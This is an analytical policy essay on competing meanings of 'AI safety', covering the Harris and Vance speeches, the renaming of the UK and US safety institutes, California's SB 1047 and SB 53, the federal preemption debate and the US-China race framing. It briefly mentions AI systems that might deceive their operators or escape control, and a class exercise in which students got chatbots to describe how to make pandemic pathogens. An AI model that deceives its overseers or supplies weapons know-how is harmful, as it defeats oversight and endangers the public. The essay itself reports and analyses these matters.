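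Critics who associate safety with censorship rarely define safety themselves. They claim that governments and companies suppress opinions in the name of protecting people. They want politically neutral AI systems and the repeal of duties to remove misinformation. This view leaves out decisions that involve no speech, such as a program's unfair rejection of a mortgage application. It also has an internal difficulty, because a government that promises AI free of ideological bias has to decide which answers are biased.

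Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups with different aims to share without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI treated civil rights, job disruption, biosecurity and model training by foreign actors as safety issues. That vagueness helps hold a coalition together, but it stops helping when the members have to decide what an auditor should check.

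### Harris's question in London

Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined a British summit on AI safety. Her goals included "Defining AI Safety", according to a White House background note in the American Presidency Project's *VP Supplemental Pool visit to London #2* (2023).

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), Harris argued that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk. She agreed that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, which people call existential threats because they could endanger humanity's existence, demand global action. But she also described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked the same question about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because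 of a faulty algorithm, and about a father whom police wrongly jail after biased facial recognition.

Harris uses "existential" in two senses in this argument, first for a threat to the survival of the species and then for a threat to one woman's life as she knows it. Her conclusion doesn't depend on the word, because it is enough that deepfake abuse is devastating, that it is already happening and that governments can do something about it. She would have been equivocating if she had argued that governments must act on deepfake abuse because they must act on existential threats and it is one.

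Wang reads the question as a challenge to the summit's priorities: "safety for whom?" On that reading, it is an effective protest, but it gives no basis for dividing money and staff between the two kinds of danger, which need partly different rules. Testing whether a model can help design a virus does nothing for the woman in the example, who needs a criminal law and a quick way to get the images removed. She would also benefit if developers tested whether image generators produce such pictures before releasing them, so the two agendas share at least one tool. Critics of catastrophe talk often say it draws attention away from cases like hers, and researchers have since tested that claim in survey experiments.

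### Vance's speech in Paris

When the summit met in Paris in February 2025, the new vice president, J. D. Vance, opened his speech by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity". He later said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). Business and free-market groups were pleased. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed a move away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting "speech-limiting" regulation.

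Vance supported safety in the national security sense, though he did not call it that. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and to block adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". He also used the censorship sense. He said that everyone wants the internet to be a safe place, but that stopping a predator from reaching a child is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that officials consider misinformation. He mocked image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black. He did not mention biased decisions about jobs or loans, or systems that escape human control.

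Near the end he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window" but that "focus matters". He therefore ranked the meanings of safety more than he dismissed them. His contrast between safety and opportunity also assumes a choice between protecting the public and advancing innovation, which Harris had called a false choice in London.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain set up the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (2025), and then US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one the same month. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institute's name within two years.

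Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that its work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both statements appear in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, but the document also announces a new team on criminal misuse and says that the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's statement can be true only if bias was never a main part of the institute's work.

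Kyle (2025) gave more detail ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination. So the government had put bias outside the institute's remit without abandoning the subject. Kyle also wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The new name fits dangers from the models badly, because "security" usually means protection against someone who intends harm, and a system may slip out of its operators' control without anyone intending harm.

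The boundary is also odd for sexual images made with AI. The criminal misuse team's subjects include AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Harris had used a closely related abuse, explicit deepfakes of an adult, as an example of the everyday harm that people neglect when they talk about existential threats. Fifteen months later, ministers in London classed sexual images made with AI as a security matter, while Vance would presumably have put them under protecting children from predators. All three would probably support a law against such images, though they'd give it different names.

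The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed "under the guise of national security". He said such standards would no longer limit innovators, then promised in the next sentence that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) understandably called this "somewhat contradictory" in *Safety secure innovation*.

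The table compares the tasks that officials and reporters described before and after each change.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Described role before | Evaluating serious risks to the public | Setting standards for testing models, defining risks and advising on how to reduce them |
| Continued | Research on the most serious risks, including those from the models themselves | Guidelines, testing and evaluation |
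| Added or newly stressed | Criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI systems, serving as industry's main contact in government, opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Excluded or not listed | Bias and freedom of speech (excluded) | Discrimination and loss of control (not listed) |

Observers disagreed about whether the US AI Safety Institute changed more than its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw its core mission continuing. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The continued testing supports MacKenzie's view, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025)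 also reports that evaluations and guidance would go on.

But two parts of the new task list support Carvao. CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and the word "demonstrable" makes it easy to set aside dangers nobody has yet demonstrated, such as loss of control. It is also to represent American interests against foreign regulation and help secure American "dominance" of international standards. Neither Harris nor Nextgov describes a similar role for the original institute. Testing whether American models are dangerous could conflict with arguing abroad against restricting them.

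The stated American mission changed more than the British one, but outside critics still saw a significant change in Britain. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of AI. Kyle's letter presents the partnership as part of the institute's continuing work, which makes it weaker evidence of a new direction but no less a reason for concern.

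### Seventy-five documents from three AI companies

Companies that build AI publish their own accounts of safety. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using critical discourse analysis, a way of examining how language gives some people authority and makes some arrangements seem normal. They searched each company's site for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results, excluding marketing and pieces by outsiders. They finished collecting in July 2025.

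Two of the researchers drafted a codebook, separately coded small batches of documents and revised the codes after each round. One of them then coded all 75 documents. The researchers looked at what each document covered, then at how it made its case, for instance through metaphors, and finally at what the documents as a whole assumed and left out.

The companies used "safety" to cover bias and misinformation, weapons and cyber misuse, and systems that might deceive the people running them. They also wrote a great deal about responsibility, meaning a duty to prevent harm, and spread that duty widely. Google's policy on prohibited uses makes users partly responsible, OpenAI wrote about cooperation between policymakers and AI providers, and Anthropic invited outside researchers to help.

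The documents are much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has actually caused. They describe committees, tests and safeguards in detail but seldom make clear who would face consequences if these failed. OpenAI's remark that there is a limit to what it can learn in a lab is true, but it also prepares readers to excuse a failure. Anthropic wanted outside regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google urged governments to be cautious about liability.

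This result is partly due to the search terms, which included "responsibility" and "mitigation", so the prominence of those themes proves little. The gap between responsibility and accountability is more informative, because "accountability" was also a search term.

Even so, the gap depends on how one reads particular passages. Google wrote that governments should change liability rules only after research had shown that existing contract and tort law didn't work. De and colleagues read this as a way of limiting outside control, but another coder might read it as addressing accountability, since it implies that people harmed by AI can already sue. Google also said that it would be undemocratic to leave some decisions about AI to companies alone. De and colleagues read this too as a claim to authority, because it treats such decisions as exceptions and leaves Google in charge of routine ones.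 They may be right, but if a concession and a claim of authority both support their conclusion, it's hard to say what a company could write that would count against it.

The methods section describes how the coders discussed and refined their codes but gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. Many interpretive researchers would reply that a score can't capture their aims, and De and colleagues did publish their codebook and documents so that others can check their readings. They also count inclusion and equitable access as part of safety, which puts their definition close to Harris's. By that standard, a document about preventing bioweapons will always seem to leave something out.

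### "Safety" in American and Chinese policy texts

Governments can share a vocabulary while attaching it to different institutions. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI from the United States, the EU and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which words appeared together. To find the words most closely tied to "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

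NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows containing each word, and p(x, y) is the share containing both. The score is 1 if the two words appear only together and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict.

In the American texts, the words with the highest scores were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), with "evaluation", "grading" and "filing" also near the top. Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering quality, which agencies and companies manage sector by sector. They argue that Chinese officials treat it as a condition of social order, and that the state maintains it by testing and registering AI services.

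The American result rests on very little text. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Because a 15-word window that moves one word at a time includes each word 15 times, those 15 windows probably represent one appearance of "robustness" in the entire American sample. The same is true of "reliability". "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety", about ten times as many, but scores only 0.18 because it is also common elsewhere. Counting shared windows instead would suggest that American officials connect safety with harm. The Chinese result rests on more text, though still not much. "Stability" appears in 135 windows, which represent about nine appearances, and 128 of those windows also contain *anquan*.

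Guo and Zhang go much further, concluding that the three governments are regulating different things under one name and that technical adjustments cannot bring their systems into line. They acknowledge that policy texts set out ideals and may not match what officials do. Even if the texts do match, two governments can agree on something specific, such as keeping AI from helping anyone make a pathogen, without agreeing on what safety means in general. The American meaning is not fixed either. The sample includes Biden's 2023 executive order, but by June 2025 the Commerce Department had removed "safety" from its institute's name. Kyle's change of one word in London would be hard to express in Chinese with *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

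## Regulation as a brake on innovation

When Vance set AI safety against AI opportunity in Paris, he gave a short version of an argument that free-market groups make at greater length. It has four premises:

1. Safety rules make AI more expensive to develop and sell.
2. The expense falls on useful work, and most heavily on small firms.
3. The harms that the rules would prevent are speculative or already illegal.
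4. A company pays more to follow many different rules than to follow one.

Those who see regulation as a brake on innovation conclude that governments should write few rules and that Congress, not the states, should write them. The expense of complying with different state laws supports only the second recommendation, since one strict federal law could easily cost a developer more than three mild state laws.

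In May 2025, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that regulation would hold back AI innovation. *Adam Thierer Testimony* (Thierer, 2025) credited the light rules of the 1990s with a digital economy that by 2022 produced over $4 trillion of output and 8.9 million jobs. He asked members to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing hundreds of definitions, compliance requirements and threats of liability. He also said that such rules would help China, which is a separate argument. The comparison with the 1990s is suggestive at best, since American internet companies also had a huge home market and plenty of investors.

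### Costs, small firms and speculative harms

Hardly anyone denies that safety rules cost something, but people dispute how much. In a prominent industry figure, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure is a forecast about economic growth and can't be used to work out what an audit or a safety plan costs.

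How much a law slows innovation can be judged by the duties it imposes. When California's legislators passed SB 53, the state's current law on the most advanced AI models, they noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily. If so, the law adds little work for them. Opponents can reply that a company is free to abandon a voluntary plan but risks a penalty for departing from one required by law, so its lawyers will make the plan as vague as they can. That may well happen, but it is an objection to the law's usefulness as much as to its burden. The maximum penalty is also small for the companies it applies to, which have annual revenue above $500 million. It is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of that revenue.

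Whether the claim about small firms holds depends heavily on the law. A small startup will not train a model large enough to fall under SB 53. But Thierer was complaining about more than 1,000 state bills, and some of them did apply to small companies. Governor Jared Polis said that the AI law he signed in Colorado in 2024 would create a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers", which includes businesses that only use AI products. He replaced it in May 2026 with a law that mainly requires notices. Critics of safety rules can therefore reasonably cite Colorado's original law as a burden on small business, but their argument is weak when they extend it to laws that cover a handful of the richest developers.

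"Speculative or already illegal" combines two claims about different harms. Discrimination, fraud and defective products are not speculative, and Thierer is right that existing laws cover them whether or not the culprit used AI. But those laws mostly apply after the harm is done, which works when a court can order compensation but not when a company has contributed to thousands of deaths and can't pay the damages.

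The objection to rules against catastrophic harms is that the evidence for such harms is thin. *SB 53* (2025), by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, accepts this and quotes an international panel of experts on the resulting "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out to be useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late for any rule to help. It gives the example of a class at MIT in which students without specialised training needed only an hour to get chatbots to name four possible pandemic pathogens and describe how to make them. The exercise showed that chatbots would supply the text, but not that an amateur could follow it in a laboratory. A law that makes developers test for such abilities and publish the results would at least produce better evidence, which is one reason to treat disclosure rules differently from bans.

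### SB 1047: start-ups and open models

California's SB 1047 gave opponents of safety rules their first big target. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, both chambers passed it in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

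The text of SB 1047 gives little support to the charge that the bill would burden start-ups. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi first replies that the bill's thresholds exclude nearly everyone. The bill covered a company that adapted another developer's large model only if the company spent more than $10 million on computing to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* stated in August 2024 that no available model reached the main threshold.

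From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of calculations in the bill's threshold, so critics could still worry that officials would lower it. But the agency could not have changed the $100 million minimum, which would have risen with inflation. As computing became cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually no longer have been covered. A start-up's remaining worry was that the large developers whose models it used might pass on their costs or stop publishing those models.

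The more serious charge is that regulation could harm open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and alter them. Nancy Pelosi and other House Democrats opposed SB 1047 partly to protect open-source AI, according to reporting that Thierer cites. They had good reason, because an early version of the bill counted a model's hazardous capabilities even if they would appear only after someone else had modified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

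The final text fully resolved one objection, that developers can't shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. But developers still had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and the bill's definition of an alteration included removing the safeguards. A company can largely prevent their removal by keeping the model's weights private, but not if it publishes them.

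Supporters replied on the campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could release open models after testing them and reasonably concluding that they lacked highly hazardous capabilities. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Supporters would say the bill should stop any model that someone could cheaply turn into a weapons adviser once it was published. The bill did not ban open models, but it made the most powerful ones riskier to publish, and whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous such models are.

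### The reasons in Newsom's veto

Business groups described the veto as a victory for innovation. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Thierer later cited the veto as one sign that Democrats also recognised the danger of overregulation.

Newsom's own reasons were more mixed. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he gave most space to the complaint that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of their actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill would give the public a false sense of security. A legislator who tried to meet this objection that the bill covered too little would have to regulate smaller models, and would then face the objection about start-ups.

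He also complained that the bill ignored where a system was in use and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. This is only partly right, because although a developer would have had the same duties whether customers used its model to plan surgery or to check spelling, those duties applied to the model rather than to each use, and they concerned only disasters. His last main reason was that rules should be based on an empirical study of where AI is heading. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

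### What changed in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to study the question. They reported in June 2025. Wiener used some of their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two texts, using AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for SB 53.

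| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
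| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Duties for data centres | Identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None |

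The main duty changed most. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge a company's decision to release a model, whereas SB 53 requires the company to set its own standard and keep to it. The penalties also differ a lot. For the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, a first violation that caused harm could have cost $10 million and a later one $30 million.

A less visible change concerns what companies must report. SB 1047 treated the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Officials who see safety mainly as a matter of national security would presumably want to know about a theft before anyone is hurt.

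Much of the narrowing of SB 53 came late. An earlier version required audits starting in 2030, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, Wiener had dropped the audits, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

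The wording changed less than the content between SB 1047 and SB 53. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called SB 1047 a "reasonable, light-touch bill", and Assembly staff called SB 53 "very light-touch". SB 1047 already had "innovation" in its full title. SB 53's title, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, moved the emphasis from making models safe to telling people about them, and the "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework". Legislators also added a finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) reported that Newsom's office presented SB 53 as a law that builds public trust.

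Industry positions shifted between SB 1047 and SB 53, though less than the outcome suggests. Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks* (2024), but it supported SB 53 outright. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress remained opposed. The trade groups CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further, although some of these groups may not have had time to respond to his latest changes.

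It is unclear whether the talk of transparency helped SB 53 succeed, because Wiener changed the duties, the penalties and the expert backing along with the wording, and the weaker duties alone might have been enough. Newsom's stated reasons don't resolve the question either, since SB 53 clearly addresses only one of his main objections, the one about evidence. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, still leaves out small specialised models and still takes no account of how customers use a system.

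### The "patchwork" argument

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most advanced models, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Now that more than one state has such a law, opponents of state rules increasingly call them a patchwork. They argue that a developer selling the same model nationwide must either follow every state's rules or build to the strictest, which lets one state set the rules for the rest.

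At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, complained that some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company facing both requirements can't solve the problem by following the strictest rule. Schruers added that small businesses feel the costs of such rules most and may withdraw from some states.

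The figures cited as evidence of a patchwork of state laws are less persuasive. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. State laws and bills on advanced models also look much alike. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill that failed in 2026, used the same 10²⁶ threshold, $500 million revenue line and 15-day deadline as SB 53. In June 2026 two members of Congress drafted a federal bill on AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites law firm analysts who said the bill's rules for large developers appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. If one federal bill can borrow from all three, a developer can probably comply with all three using much the same paperwork.

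SB 53 includes two provisions that limit the patchwork of rules. It lets California accept a company's compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, and it overrides new rules on the same subject by the state's cities and counties. California's legislators evidently see a patchwork of local rules within the state as a problem.

Opponents of preemption mostly reply that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. Whether that is true depends on the proposal. A moratorium stops state laws without replacing them. A federal ceiling sets a national standard that states may not exceed, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further.

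### Federal attempts to override state laws

The first serious proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. Thierer supported it as a "learning period" and pointed out that existing consumer and civil rights law would still apply. That is true, but no existing law required developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, so the critics were right about the most advanced models. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. Supporters also failed to get preemption into that year's defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

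President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a theory that federal rules already override conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

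Events in Utah made the promise of a national standard harder to believe. In February, before proposing one, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary.

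The federal draft of June 2026, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote, offered more in exchange. For three years, states could not have regulated how companies develop models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. As written, these requirements were tougher than those in SB 53.

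Even so, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures. Fiefia, one of the signatories, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", meaning that states must be free to respond to new dangers. But Thierer could use the same sentence to argue that legislators should wait, because any detailed rule they write now will soon be out of date.

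In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. Citing Trahan's office, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they said it would "federalize" the laws of California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would impose federal duties in the same areas. The charge that it replaces state rules with none therefore does not apply, though states could no longer go further than the federal rules.

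In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan released an outline that makes the bill's federal standards a minimum rather than a maximum for state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version addresses the complaint about losing state protections, but it gives up most of what the industry wanted from preemption, since states could still add different requirements.

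Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" if, for example, a state demands faster incident reports but the federal law covers more kinds of incident. Alan Butler of EPIC hopes that a federal law as strong as the best state laws would leave states with little reason to add more. None of the three panellists in December showed much confidence that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

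### "Pause", "pace", "brakes" and "stifle"

People who argue about slowing AI down use several similar-sounding words that commit them to different things. "Pause" is the most demanding, because someone who calls for one has to say what must stop, who must stop it and when it may start again. The 2023 open letter specified six months, which Senator Blumenthal dismissed as unrealistic. Opponents of safety rules also call for a kind of pause when they propose a moratorium on state laws, which asks legislators to stop while everyone learns more. Thierer said it would give innovators "breathing space". The 2023 signatories wanted time for much the same reason, but they asked AI developers to stop.

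"Pace" is a less demanding word. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and there was also a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed only to the first step and that Altman promised to match it. A call to pace AI implies that people should choose its speed, but doesn't specify one, and companies can host evaluators without slowing down at all. This vagueness probably made it easier for rivals to agree.

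Politicians use the word "pace" in nearly the opposite sense from Amodei, who uses it for a speed of AI development that people set. Newsom wrote in his veto that regulation must "keep pace with the technology", and Obernolte, in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), wants a framework that "keeps pace without undermining American innovation". Both describe law as having to keep up with AI's development.

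Trump rejected slowing AI development. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and the Associated Press, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, report that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised three days later never to "stifle" AI. Taken literally, the remark about brakes rules out any deliberate slowing, including Amodei's proposed coordination between companies. It rules out audits and safety plans only if they slow development, which is disputed. Supporters of regulation can also use the metaphor, because cars need working brakes.

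Speakers who use the word "stifle" reveal almost nothing about their position, because nobody favours stifling anything. CalChamber used it against SB 1047, while Wiener promised that SB 53 would show that "safety does not stifle success". A speaker's position becomes clearer only when listeners know which rules the speaker thinks would stifle innovation.

Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026, the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Wiener had removed outside audits from SB 53 to reduce opposition. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that ignores it would face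 embarrassment but no fine.

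## The race with China as an argument for and against restrictions

Thierer claims that AI regulation would help China, an argument that applies even to cheap rules. If two countries are racing for something that matters enormously, a rule that causes even a short delay could be a mistake. Supporters of chip export controls also cite the race with China, but they use it to argue for more government restrictions.

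### One premise, two conclusions

The race argument against safety rules is the "help to China" case against the audit in general form, with three premises:

1. The United States and China are racing for a decisive advantage in AI.
2. Safety rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones.
3. Losing ground to China would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

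Supporters of export controls accept the first premise but replace the other two. They say that Chinese developers depend on advanced chips that the United States can withhold, and that the setback to China would outweigh American chipmakers' lost sales.

The second premises of these arguments are independent, since one is about how American law affects American laboratories and the other is about how a hardware shortage affects Chinese ones. A speaker can therefore accept either argument and reject the other, and people in the debate hold every combination of views.

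| | Supports chip controls | Opposes or doubts chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Says the race rules out binding limits on developers | US officials who rejected a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it | David Sacks, formerly the White House AI "czar" |
| Supports some binding rules | Anthropic, which backed SB 53 | Abiri |

Sacks praised Trump for revoking Biden's executive order on AI, arguing that China would not have restrained its own companies in the same way. He also said he would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own chips. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports both remarks and shows that the claim about Chinese companies does little to settle the debate over restrictions.

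People who agree that America must win the AI race with China may mean different things by winning. Senior Biden officials feared that China might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the ablest people. They thought that whoever reached it first might dominate for good, so they tried to cut off China's supply of chips. Several Trump officials doubt that AGI is close. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Selling chips to China helps the other side if the race is to reach AGI first, but it can count as winning if the goal is for the world to use American technology.

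### From China's 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and three co-authors. The paper traces how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the four authors wrote the article and another edits Transformer, so the article and the paper should count as one source. The article says that research organisations helped shape the chip controls, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of them.

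*Transformer* dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

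The following year, Facebook cited competition with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and his notes for the hearing said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry then regularly cited competition with China to resist antitrust and privacy law and to ask for public money. In 2021 the trade group CCIA published a paper on the national security dangers of four antitrust bills. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

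The race did not yet dominate press coverage of AI. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

The race framing gained institutional backing in Washington. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed, Schmidt and its director started a privately funded successor with the same goals. Several people who had worked at CSET or the commission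 later helped design the chip controls of October 2022. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the related talk of a cold war largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 used the race with China as an argument against the bill. A campaign website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

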